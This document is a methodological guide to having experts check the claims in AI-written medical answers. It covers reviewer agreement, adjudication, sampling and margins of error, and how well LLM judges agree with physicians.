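The gap of 18 points is uncertain because the intervals overlap and the questions differed. According to the published figures, the pairs agreed on 41 of the 60 questions, with an AC1 of 0.50. If the researchers calculated AC1 from right and wrong answers, both physicians were right on 36 questions and both were wrong on five. Individual accuracy would then be about 76%, close to the 73.3% for questions with one physician, so easier questions are unlikely to explain much of the gap.

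On the same assumption, the third physician must have answered all 19 disputed questions correctly. That is surprisingly good for a panel whose members were each right about three quarters of the time. If three physicians each independently had a 76% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 85% of the time. Another study might therefore find a smaller gain. Choosing an exam answer also differs from checking a claim against its sources.

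Review takes less expert time if the second reader checks the first reader's work instead of starting afresh. Zheng and colleagues used this method for *MedPRMBench*, where 86 physicians reviewed 14,982 pieces of medical reasoning, most with deliberately inserted errors. A second physician checked the first one's work in 98.6% of records. A model trained on the reviewed data caught 6.55 percentage points more errors than one trained without physician review, and its false-alarm rate on correct reasoning was 2.1%, compared with 5.6%. This suggests that the review improved the labels, but it doesn't separate the second physician's contribution from the first's.

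In *LiveClin* (2026), one physician labelled each case and another inspected it, sending it back until they agreed. They initially disagreed in 8.7% of cases, which the researchers interpret as high agreement. But the inspecting physician did not give an independent second verdict, and the two may sometimes have agreed only because one gave in.

Zheng's team avoided this problem by having physicians independently annotate a subset of 1,000 items, and the 84.7% agreement comes from that subset. A claim-level review can similarly use a checker for most claims, but have a random sample judged twice from scratch and publish the agreement for that sample.

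### Adjudication

When earlier verdicts on a claim differ, an adjudicator settles it, which can add a lot of work. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), clinical experts answered 500 questions about the records of people with a blood cancer. They agreed on 65.2% of the answers, and adjudication settled another 28.6%. The researchers excluded the remaining 6.2% because both experts or the adjudicator had abstained.

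Suppose two reviewers judge 2,000 claims and each disputed claim takes ten minutes to adjudicate. Adjudication will take 33 hours if they disagree on 10% of the claims and 117 hours if they disagree on 35%. A calibration round gives the team an early estimate of the adjudication time.

Chen and colleagues recommend choosing a neutral adjudicator in advance and sending back only disputed items. They warn against deciding the final labels by majority vote, which is sensible advice for finding errors because a lone reviewer may have seen a paper that the others missed. The adjudicator should see each reviewer's sources and reasons, but not their names or job titles, and decide based on the evidence.

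A lone objection can also be mistaken. Prem's physicians flagged 17 of the 90 exam questions as possibly inaccurate or illogical, and 16 of those were flagged by only one physician. Another physician upheld the original answer every time, but could consult OpenEvidence, an AI tool that may share blind spots with the models that wrote the questions. Cecil and Freedman's adjudicators, by contrast, confirmed most of the suspected errors. A team can't assume that either the dissenter or the majority is right.

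Adjudication also misses mistakes that reviewers share. If the reconstruction of Prem's results is correct, both physicians were wrong on five questions, and no disagreement revealed the errors. The adjudicator can find such mistakes by rechecking a random sample of agreed claims alongside the disputed ones.

Removing unresolved claims makes the results look more settled than they are. Zheng and colleagues accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and excluded 1,600 items that failed this test. This may suit a training set, which needs clean labels, but in a review of AI answers it could remove the errors that models are least able to recognise.

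### Keeping the spread of verdicts

Reviewers sometimes still disagree after they have corrected careless mistakes, clarified the guideline and read the same evidence. A majority label then hides this disagreement, which readers need to know about.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| All five say "right" | 80 | 88 |
| Three say "right", two say "wrong" | 12 | 0 |
| All five say "wrong" | 8 | 12 |
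| Error rate by majority vote | 8% | 12% |
| Average share of "wrong" verdicts | 12.8% | 12% |

System A makes a third fewer errors when claims are judged by majority vote, but the systems are about equal when the experts' verdicts are averaged, because each disputed claim then counts as 40% wrong. If all 12 disputed claims were in fact wrong, system A's error rate would be 20%.

The average shows that A's apparent lead depends entirely on how the team treats disputed claims. It is not necessarily closer to the truth, since two "wrong" verdicts out of five don't mean a 40% chance that the claim is wrong. If the team publishes each reviewer's verdict and reason, readers can decide for themselves how to treat disputed claims.

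When experts disagree about a single claim, their reasons matter more than how many took each side. A researcher deciding what to believe about colchicine can use the fact that three experts gave most weight to the Cochrane review and two to CLEAR SYNERGY. Knowing only that three said the claim was right and two said it was wrong doesn't help with that decision.

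## How many claims must be checked, and which ones?

With 100 expert hours, a team can estimate an error rate of around 10% to within about three percentage points, provided reviewers miss nothing and the claims come from enough different answers. If the team spends the same hours checking every claim in a smaller number of long answers, it covers over 50% more claims but gets a less precise estimate. How it chooses claims also determines whether it can publish an error rate or only a list of errors.

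### Three different error rates

The team first has to decide which error rate it wants. For example, one answer might have 40 claims, four of them wrong, while another has five claims, two of them wrong.

| Error rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all claims that are wrong | 6 ÷ 45 | 13% |
| Average of the answers' own error rates | (10% + 40%) ÷ 2 | 25% |
| Share of answers with at least one wrong claim | 2 ÷ 2 | 100% |

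Researchers use all three. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) reports the second. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), which covers answers to legal questions, reports the first and third. It also reports a stricter version of each, which counts a claim as an error only if the reference contradicts it and ignores claims that the reference neither supports nor contradicts.

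The rest of this section uses the share of all claims. To estimate it, the team must account for the number of claims in each answer. If it picks answers at random and checks four claims from each, a claim in the five-claim answer is eight times as likely to be checked as one in the 40-claim answer. A plain average of the verdicts would estimate the second rate in the table. The team can correct this by weighting each verdict by the number of claims in its answer. Or it can give answers with more claims a proportionally higher chance of selection and check the same number of claims from each, so that every claim has the same chance of being checked.

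*Optimal two-stage sampling for mean estimation in multilevel populations* (2021) compares two-stage sampling designs for when group size is related to the outcome. This probably applies to AI answers, since longer answers in SciConBench tended to have lower precision.

### The margin of error

For claims that are independent of one another, the 95% margin of error is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

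Here p is the error rate and n is the number of claims. With an error rate of 10%, 100 claims give a margin of ±5.9 percentage points and 400 claims give ±2.9. Halving the margin takes four times as many claims.

This formula is good enough for planning but unreliable for small samples and rare errors. If reviewers find four errors in 100 claims, it gives an interval from 0.2% to 7.8%. The Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate slightly towards 50%, runs from 1.6% to 9.8%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) tested several methods on simulated data. With fewer than 50 cases and a high share of correct ones, this formula's 95% interval often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and occasionally only about 60% of the time. The Wilson interval and the similar Agresti–Coull interval contained it close to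 95% of the time.

### Why claims from one answer are not independent

Claims in the same answer often share a source, so a model that misreads one trial may get several claims wrong. Once reviewers have checked a few claims from an answer, checking another adds less information than checking a claim from a different answer.

The intracluster correlation, ρ (rho), measures how much errors cluster within answers. A value of 0 means that errors cluster no more than expected by chance, and a value of 1 means that every answer is entirely right or entirely wrong. If 10% of claims are wrong and ρ is 0.2, a claim has a 28% chance of being wrong when another claim in the same answer is wrong.

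The design effect shows how much this similarity increases the variance of the estimate, for m claims per answer:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The effective sample size is the number of claims divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent claims that would be equally informative. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect. The next table compares two ways of checking 400 claims, assuming a 10% error rate and a ρ of 0.2.

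| | 50 answers, 8 claims each | 200 answers, 2 claims each |
|---|---|---|
| Design effect | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Effective sample size | 167 | 333 |
| Margin of error | ±4.6 points | ±3.2 points |

Ignoring the bunching would give ±2.9 points in both cases.

The value of 0.2 is an assumption, and real values vary widely. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on three language-model tests that contain groups of related questions. The standard error, which determines the margin, rose by 10% on one reading test, rose by 88% on a set of maths problems translated into several languages, and tripled on another reading test. Under the design-effect formula, these increases correspond to a ρ of roughly 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. None of the tests involved claims from medical answers, so a team should estimate ρ from its own data.

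A small pilot can't estimate ρ precisely. In *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015) describe two ways to handle this problem in medical trials. Researchers can assume a cautiously high value, which may make the trial larger than necessary, or they can estimate ρ from the first part of the trial's data and then adjust the sample size. Rutterford and colleagues also warn that the simple formula gives too small a sample size when groups differ in size, which is a reason to check the same number of claims from each answer.

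The design effect applies when the team wants to generalise to other answers from the same system. If the team cares only about these 50 answers and checks every claim in them, there is no sampling error, although reviewers may still make mistakes.

### How many claims to check per answer

Checking two claims from each of 200 answers gives a smaller margin of error than checking eight from each of 50, but it takes longer because reviewers have to read four times as many answers. If reading an answer and getting to know its sources takes 20 minutes, and checking each claim takes another six, the 50-answer plan needs about 57 hours and the 200-answer plan about 107.

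Organisers of household surveys face the same trade-off, because travelling to a village costs far more than interviewing one more person there. Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, give a formula for the best number of interviews per place, which works equally well for claims per answer:

best m = √((cost per answer ÷ cost per claim) × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ)

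The formula follows from the fixed time budget. If each answer takes A minutes to read and each claim takes C minutes to check, the number of answers is the budget divided by (A + C × m), where m is the number of claims checked per answer. Substituting that into the variance leaves two terms that depend on m. The first, A × (1 − ρ) ÷ m, falls as m increases because reviewers spread the reading time over more verdicts. The second, C × ρ × m, rises because the extra claims repeat information. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal.

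With times of 20 and six minutes and a ρ of 0.2, the best m is √(3.33 × 4) = 3.7, or about four. The table shows what 100 hours of review would achieve if one reviewer judged each claim and the true error rate were 10%.

| Claims per answer | Answers | Claims | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | 230 | 230 | ±3.9 points |
| 2 | 187 | 374 | 312 | ±3.3 |
| 4 | 136 | 544 | 340 | ±3.2 |
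| 8 | 88 | 704 | 293 | ±3.4 |
| 20 | 42 | 840 | 175 | ±4.4 |

Missing the best number of claims by a few widens the margin of error only slightly. If ρ were 0.05, the best number would be eight, but checking four would widen the margin by only about 5%. If ρ were 0.5, the best number would be two, and checking four would widen it by about 7%. Aliaga and Ren found similarly small losses in real surveys. In Ethiopia, interviewers spoke to 34 women per place when 15 would have been best, which made the margin 9% wider.

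A team that checks four claims per answer can't tell how many answers contain at least one error, since the error may be among the claims it didn't check. To find out, it has to check every claim in the answers it selects and accept a wider margin of error for the claim error rate.

### When reviewers find no errors

If reviewers check n independent claims and find no errors, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the system's error rate is about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because a system with error rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of making no errors in n claims, and that chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. Reviewers who find no errors in 300 claims can therefore conclude only that the error rate is probably below 1%.

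Researchers use the same rule for side effects that did not occur in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and also recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. For AI answers, the equivalent question is how many errors reviewers miss. If they catch only 60% of errors, the limit rises from 1% to 1.7%. If the 300 claims also came from 75 answers with a ρ of 0.2, the effective sample size would be about 188, and the limit would be roughly 2.7%.

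The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for patients of different ages and sexes. If only 60 of the 300 claims were recommendations, the review could not rule out an error rate of up to 5% for recommendations.

A random sample of claims can easily miss rare, severe errors. If one claim in 1,000 could lead to serious harm and each answer contained 20 claims, about one answer in 50 would contain such a claim, but a random sample of 300 claims would have only a 26% chance of including at least one. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, reviewers would have to check 3,000 claims and find no severe errors. At six minutes per claim, that would take 300 hours, not counting the time to read the answers.

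Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how little a clean result proves when harm is rare. Suppose a system causes harm in either 0.1% or 0.05% of trials. After 520 trials without harm, the odds that the true rate is 0.1% are still 77% of what they were before. Enlarging a random sample adds evidence slowly, so Kaur recommends tests that distinguish safe from unsafe systems more sharply. A hypothetical test might provoke harm from an unsafe system 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. A single harmless result from it would be as informative as about 4,400 harmless results from ordinary prompts.

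A team could write questions likely to produce dangerous mistakes, such as questions about doses for people with kidney failure or about trials that excluded high-risk patients. A severe error in an answer proves that the system can make that error, but the share of these questions it answers with errors does not show how often it makes errors in ordinary use.

### Which claims to choose

The simplest method gives every claim the same chance of selection. The error rate in the sample then estimates the system's error rate without adjustment, but reviewers spend most of their time confirming correct claims.

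With stratified sampling, the team divides the claims into groups and decides how many to check from each. It then weights each group's error rate by the group's share of all claims. The table uses the earlier set of 2,000 claims, with invented error rates of 5% for the 1,400 trial findings, 15% for the 400 general effects and 35% for the 200 recommendations, which give an overall error rate of 10%. Each method selects 300 claims, and the margins of error don't account for errors clustering within answers.

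| Method | Findings, effects, recommendations checked | Errors found | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | About 210, 60, 30 | 30 | ±3.4 points |
| Stratified, in proportion to group size | 210, 60, 30 | 30 | ±3.2 |
| Stratified, equal numbers | 100, 100, 100 | 55 | ±3.4 |
| Stratified, best for the overall rate | 168, 79, 53 | 39 | ±3.1 |
| Riskiest claims only | 0, 100, 200 | 85 | No overall rate |

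With equal numbers, reviewers find nearly twice as many errors as with random sampling, and the margin is about the same. But 55 errors in 300 claims is 18%, so the team must reweight the result:

0.70 × 5% + 0.20 × 15% + 0.10 × 35% = 10%

Error rate estimates are most precise when reviewers check more claims from large groups and from groups in which verdicts vary. If nearly every claim in a group is right, a few checks are enough to estimate its error rate. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends the same allocation of human reviews. It usually saves only a modest number of reviews. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), which combines human reviews with a language model's ratings, this kind of allocation reduced the number of human reviews by up to 12.9%.

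In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts checked 100 claims from AI answers about European heart guidelines. Automatic checks had accepted all 100, and the experts did not know what other reviewers or software had concluded. They found two errors among 89 randomly chosen claims and three among 11 that a second language model had disputed. The raw error rate was 5%, but disputed claims made up a much larger share of the sample than of all 14,274 accepted claims. Reweighting to correct for this gave an error rate of 3.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. That is about 450 wrong claims among the 14,274, with a plausible range of 95 to 963.

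All five errors were close to the truth. For example, one gave a threshold of 175 heartbeats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. With only 100 claims, the experts could easily have missed a rare but more dangerous kind of error.

A team can also give each claim its own chance of selection, based on how likely it is to be wrong, instead of forming groups. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes this method for human ratings. The researchers collect ratings for a random batch and use them to predict where a language model will be wrong. They then select more items where they expect larger errors, and weight each result by one divided by its chance of selection. In a claim-level review, a wrong claim with a one-in-two chance of selection would count as two wrong claims, and one with a one-in-20 chance would count as 20.

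The weights can make the estimate unstable. If the prediction gives a claim a one-in-200 chance of being checked and the reviewer finds it wrong, that single verdict adds 200 errors to the estimate. Setting a minimum chance for every claim limits how much one verdict can add. One method in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) mixes in 10% random sampling for stability.

Checking only the most suspicious claims is the fastest way to find errors if the suspicions are reasonably accurate. It suits a developer who wants errors to fix, but it can't give an overall error rate because the other claims are never checked. A team that needs both can split its time between the suspicious claims and a random sample of the rest.

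### A second review or more claims?

If two reviewers judge every claim, the team can check only half as many answers in the same time. The table compares one reviewer per claim with two, given 100 hours of reviewer time, four claims per answer and a true error rate of 10%. Each reviewer is assumed to catch 60% of errors independently and never reject a correct claim.

| | One reviewer | Two reviewers |
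|---|---|---|
| Answers | 136 | 68 |
| Claims | 544 | 272 |
| Share of errors caught | 60% | 84% |
| Apparent error rate | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| 95% confidence interval | 3.5% to 8.5% | 4.2% to 12.6% |

The single-reviewer plan gives a narrower interval, but that interval excludes the true rate. Two reviewers are the better choice here unless the team corrects for missed errors. If each reviewer caught 95% of errors, one reviewer would be better, because a second would find little that the first had missed. On these assumptions, the two plans are about equally accurate when each reviewer catches roughly 83% of errors.

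*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports rating more items, as it found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. But the study tested only whether a repeated evaluation would rank systems in the same order. A ranking can stay the same even if reviewers miss many errors, as long as they miss a similar share for each system, but the measured error rates would be too low.

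A compromise is to have a second reviewer judge a random share of the claims. Jung and colleagues did something similar when they checked SciConBench's questions. Two medical students judged ten questions to test the guidelines and settle disagreements, then another ten independently to measure agreement. Agreement was high, so they split the remaining 80. Agreement doesn't measure what share of errors reviewers catch, so a review also needs planted errors.

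### A plan for 100 expert hours

This plan again uses 20 minutes per answer and six minutes per claim. It assumes that 10% of claims are wrong, and that reviewers catch 60% of wrong claims and reject 2% of correct ones.

| Step | Work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Two reviewers judge the same 32 claims from eight answers, then meet for an hour | 13.7 |
| First reviews | 280 claims, four from each of 70 answers | 51.3 |
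| Second reviews | 56 of these claims, from 14 randomly chosen answers | 10.3 |
| Planted errors | 30 altered claims, spread over the other 56 answers | 3.0 |
| Adjudication | About 42 claims at ten minutes each | 7.0 |
| Reserve | Undecided claims and checks that take longer than expected | 14.7 |
| **Total** | | **100** |

The team excludes the pilot's verdicts from the final result because the guidelines may change after the pilot. For the main review, it selects answers with probability proportional to their number of claims, then picks four claims at random from each.

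The adjudicator examines every claim that either reviewer marked wrong, which should remove most false alarms. About 18 of the 42 claims are planted errors that reviewers caught, and these go through adjudication just as real errors do.

If reviewers missed nothing, the 280 claims would give a margin of ±4.4 points. If they caught only 60% of errors (a sensitivity of 60%), they would find an error rate of about 6%, which the team would correct to 10%. The correction widens the margin to about ±6.5 points, partly because 30 planted errors give only a rough estimate of sensitivity. So after 100 hours, the team could say the error rate is probably between about 3% and 17%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a system with 10% errors from one with 30%, but not from one with 15%.

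Comparing two systems within the same 100 hours is harder still. With 35 answers from each, the margin for the difference between their error rates would be about ±9 points, even if reviewers caught every error. Miller recommends giving both systems the same questions and analysing the difference on each question, because some questions are hard for every system. If the systems' error rates had a correlation of 0.25 across the questions, the margin would fall to just under ±8 points.

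The plan does not measure omissions. Checking each answer for four required facts, at six minutes each, would take another 28 hours. A team that considers omissions more dangerous than false claims could check about half as many answers for both.

The team should decide how to use the reserve before it sees any error rates. If it checks extra answers only when the first result looks bad, the final error rate will tend to be too low. A sensible order is to finish undecided claims first, then use any remaining time to check new, randomly chosen answers.

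### What to fix beforehand and what to report

A written plan prevents the team from choosing the most convenient error rate, label or exclusion after seeing the results. Registering it publicly with a date lets others check whether the team followed it.

| Fix before the first verdict | Report with the results |
|---|---|
| Systems, settings and prompts | Exact model versions and the dates of the answers |
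| Source of the questions and how to select them | Numbers of questions, answers and claims per answer |
| Splitting method, verdict labels and severity grades | Full instructions, with examples |
| Which error rate to estimate and each claim's chance of selection | Raw counts, weights, the estimated ρ and an interval that allows for it |
| Reviewers' specialties, what they see and any time limit | Number of reviewers, their experience and pay, and the time per claim |
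| Rules for second reviews, adjudication and undecided claims | Agreement, sensitivity, and all disputed or undecided claims |
| Use of the reserve and when to stop | Every change to the plan, with the reason |

Several guidelines cover the more general items. TRIPOD-LLM is for studies that develop or evaluate language models, according to *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline*. CHART is for studies of chatbots that give health advice. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, which tested answers about vitamin D deficiency in children, lists some of the details that are important under CHART. They include model identifiers, how researchers developed the prompts, the reference standard, archived answers and potentially harmful responses. The model identifier matters because a company can replace the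 model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name.

The *MI-CLAIM checklist for generative AI clinical studies* is the most directly relevant to expert verdicts. Its items cover the annotation guidelines, the annotators' level of experience, their agreement scores, and how much of the code and data the researchers are sharing. For a claim-level review, full sharing would include every claim with its source and individual verdicts, so that others could recalculate the error rate or challenge a single judgement.

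*Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to kidney medicine studies and found that many omitted details of the model or prompts and few shared code. A team should download the current version of a guideline before it starts, since guidelines change and some items cannot be reconstructed later, such as the time spent on each claim if the software did not record it.

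Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*, stress that these guidelines exist to help researchers write complete reports. A completed checklist therefore doesn't show that a study was done well. A team could report every item even if its reviewers missed most of the errors, but readers would at least have the figures they need to notice.

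## How much of the checking can a language model take over?

A language model can judge every claim in a large set, but experts still have to find out how often it is wrong. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM judge. It can play three roles in a review.

| Role of the judge | What the judge does | What experts still do |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing experts | Gives the final verdict on every claim | Test the judge on a sample beforehand |
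| Proposing suspect claims | Flags claims that may be wrong | Check the flagged claims |
| Supplying cheap verdicts | Gives a provisional verdict on every claim | Check a random sample, which corrects the judge's error rate |

Researchers often let a language model replace experts as the judge of AI output after little testing. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies. In 13 of them, no human experts helped to validate the model's judgments, and in another 21, only one to four experts did.

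### Judges compared with physicians

Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, tested a "jury" of ten language models that decides by majority vote. Two AI systems each wrote discharge summaries for 30 patients at Stanford. For each patient, senior physicians had chosen three facts that a good summary must include. Seven physicians then judged whether each of the 60 summaries contained its three facts, and their majority verdict became the reference.

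The jury's agreement with this reference (kappa) was 0.81 for the summaries written with GPT-4o and 0.75 for those written with DeepSeek-R1. For comparison, each physician's agreement with the majority of the other six averaged 0.67 on the GPT-4o summaries.

The researchers decided in advance to accept the jury if its kappa was at most 0.10 below a single physician's. On the GPT-4o summaries, the jury's kappa was 0.15 higher (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.29), and the whole interval was well within the limit. On the DeepSeek summaries, it was 0.02 higher, but the interval (−0.11 to 0.15) extended just past the limit. The DeepSeek result is therefore weaker than the reported P value (below 0.001) suggests.

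The physicians had also done the hardest part of the work by choosing the facts. The jury only had to check whether a summary contained those facts, and did not have to assess whether they were true or important.

*Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) presents MedVAL, a method that trains language models to judge medical texts by using texts with artificial errors, so the training needs no physician labels. For the test, 12 physicians graded the risk in 840 AI-written texts, such as radiology summaries and answers about medicines. The researchers had told the models that wrote the texts to put errors of varying severity into about three quarters of them.

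| Judge | Unsafe texts caught | Safe texts passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, untrained | 83.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o, trained with MedVAL | 79.2% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 85.8% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with MedVAL | 83.9% | 75.2% |

Training made both judges raise fewer false alarms but miss slightly more unsafe texts. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o did no worse than a single physician, but they could test this only on the 90 texts that several physicians had graded.

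The best recent evidence on judges newer than GPT-4o comes from successors to HealthBench, which uses a judge to decide whether an answer meets criteria written by physicians. OpenAI's researchers compared GPT-4.1's grades with 60,896 physician grades and reported a macro-F1 of 0.709. This measure averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a judge can't score well by always choosing the more common label. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the comparison on a sample and got 0.707.

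For *JHealthBench-L*, the Japanese version, researchers tested nine judge set-ups in late 2026 on 997 criteria with adjudicated physician verdicts. The set-ups scored between 0.795 and 0.851 on a similar measure. Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, scored highest and GPT-6.1 Sol scored lowest, so the strongest general model is not necessarily the best judge.

A judge's agreement with experts also depends on what it is asked to assess. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge that sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four defined categories matched physicians 93.1% of the time (kappa 0.85). In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of answers about eye problems, a judge's kappa with a senior ophthalmologist was 0.79 for accuracy but only 0.44 for completeness. *AI Consilium* (2026) therefore recommends validating a judge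 separately for each criterion.

The least favourable results come from *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026), which tested six open models as judges of German hospital texts. Replacing the expert panel with a judge changed 57.2% of the scores on rating scales and 41.7% of the winners in comparisons of two texts, and the judge missed 10.2% of clinical errors. Swapping the order of the two texts reversed between 17% and 34% of a judge's choices.

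### Why splitting lost in the eConsult study

In an eConsult, a doctor sends a specialist a written question and the specialist replies based on the patient's records. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 answer 40 real eConsults. Three physicians judged whether each AI answer agreed with the specialist's reply. By majority vote, 20 of the 40 did.

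The researchers then tried to reproduce these verdicts automatically. One method gave a judge both answers and asked whether they agreed. The other split the AI answer into claims, checked each against the specialist's reply, and counted the two as agreeing if the reply supported at least 80% of the claims.

| Method | F1 | Kappa with the physicians' majority |
|---|---|---|
| Best whole-answer judge (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.89 (0.75 to 0.96) | 0.75 (0.47 to 0.90) |
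| Splitting and verifying | 0.73 (0.55 to 0.86) | 0.40 (0.12 to 0.65) |

The intervals overlap, and the researchers picked the best of several judges on the same 40 cases, so the true gap may be smaller. But there is good reason to expect splitting to do worse here. The physicians told the researchers that one or two claims, such as whether to start a new drug, usually decided their verdict, while the splitting method gave every claim the same weight. If 12 of 13 claims match the specialist's reply, 92% have support and the answer passes, even if the thirteenth recommends a drug the specialist advised against.

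The long AI answers averaged 24.9 claims, and the specialist's reply did not address 48.9% of them. These claims may be true and useful, but a short reply can't confirm them. If they count as unsupported, hardly any answer can reach 80% support. If they are left out, average support is almost exactly 80%, so one minor claim can change the verdict.

The study therefore shows that a simple percentage of supported claims is a poor way to decide whether two doctors would give the same advice. It does not show that splitting an answer into claims is worse for finding errors, because nobody measured whether either method could identify the wrong claim. A team that wants to compare advice and find errors can keep the separate verdicts and have an expert mark the claims that decide the answer's conclusion.

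### Is a judge good enough if it agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other?

A common argument for replacing experts with a language model judge is that the judge need only agree with them as well as they agree with one another. The eConsult study appears to support this argument, and its judge did better than the abstract suggests. The abstract compares the judge's kappa of 0.75 with 0.69 to 0.90 for the physicians, but each physician was scored against a majority that included their own vote. In the fairer pairwise comparison, the judge's kappa with each physician was between 0.55 and 0.65, while pairs of physicians had kappas of 0.34 to 0.59.

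Other comparisons favour the judge unfairly. *JHealthBench-L* compared judges with adjudicated verdicts but compared physicians with one another, and pairs of physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria. Two physicians who were each right 86% of the time and made independent mistakes would agree on only about 76%. A judge that matches the adjudicated verdicts about 85% of the time could therefore be about as accurate as a single physician but appear much better.

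The condition for accepting a judge can also be too easy to meet. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) followed good practice by using three senior physicians who had not written the criteria and could not see one another's verdicts. But it accepted the judge if the 95% confidence interval of the judge's score included the physicians' average. A smaller test gives a wider interval, so a team could make a poor judge more likely to pass by collecting less evidence.

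Even a fair comparison of agreement can't justify replacing experts if the judge and the answering model make the same mistakes. If both learned from the same outdated guideline, for example, the answering model could repeat an old dose and the judge could approve it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on general test questions, judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake. A judge validated on one model's answers may therefore be too lenient with another's.

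Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, found a more reassuring result when judges could read the source. They altered facts in source passages, had three models answer questions from the altered text, and asked the same models to check the answers against the original passages. Judges caught errors in their own model's answers about as well as the other judges did (a difference of −0.5 percentage points, −2.7 to 1.7), which shows that they were not lenient towards their own model. But the errors came from the altered passages, so the experiment could not reveal false information that a judge and an answering model had both learned in training.

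Supplying the source should still help, because the judge can then check the claim against it instead of relying on its training. This works best for specific figures, such as COLCOT's event rates. No single passage settles whether all patients should take colchicine after a heart attack, so shared errors remain a risk for recommendations.

Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The design-effect formula for claims from the same answer also applies here:

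effective number of judges = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

All nine judges were wrong at once on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in a thousand. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21, at which ten judges provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. However, the errors of the most accurate judges were more strongly correlated.

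The argument also fails if the experts agree because they miss the same errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and 40 of these errors are too subtle for any reviewer to notice in the time available. Two experts and the judge could agree on every claim and all report an error rate of 6% instead of 10%. A better judge that caught the 40 subtle errors would agree with the experts less often and might fail the test. This is a practical concern, since GPT-5 found errors that Cecil and Freedman's reviewers had missed, and also missed some that people found.

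A language model can also reach the same verdict as a clinician for different reasons. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) used language models to judge whether medical answers left out important information. When a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of cases. A developer who relied on the model's explanation would often fix the wrong thing.

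The case for replacing experts would be stronger if a study compared the judge and individual experts with the same reference, containing planted errors and verdicts that adjudicators reached by consulting sources. The study would also report sensitivity and specificity for each type of claim and use answers from the models that the judge will later assess. None of these studies does all of this for answers to medical research questions.

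### Using a judge to propose suspect claims

A judge too unreliable to replace experts can still save them time. Suppose 2,000 claims include 200 errors, and a judge performs as well on them as the trained GPT-4o did on whole texts in MedVAL.

| | Truly wrong | Truly correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 158 | 169 | 327 |
| Not flagged | 42 | 1,631 | 1,673 |
| Total | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

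At six minutes per claim, experts could check the flagged claims in 33 hours instead of spending 200 hours on all of them. Nearly half of the flagged claims would be wrong, compared with a tenth of the full set. The experts would not see the 42 errors among the unflagged claims.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why the judge should check each claim against evidence rather than use a fixed list of criteria. The researchers inserted a single medical error into each AI answer and had clinicians review a sample. In 80% of the reviews, the clinicians thought the error could change a diagnosis or treatment. The researchers then scored the original and altered answers on HealthBench's criteria. The most common result was a tie, because no criterion mentioned the altered fact. With each tie counted as half a win, the original answer won only 59.9% of the time, compared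 with 50% for guessing.

HealthBench's validation has this limit too. A judge can apply every criterion exactly as a physician would and still miss a hundredfold overdose that no criterion covers.

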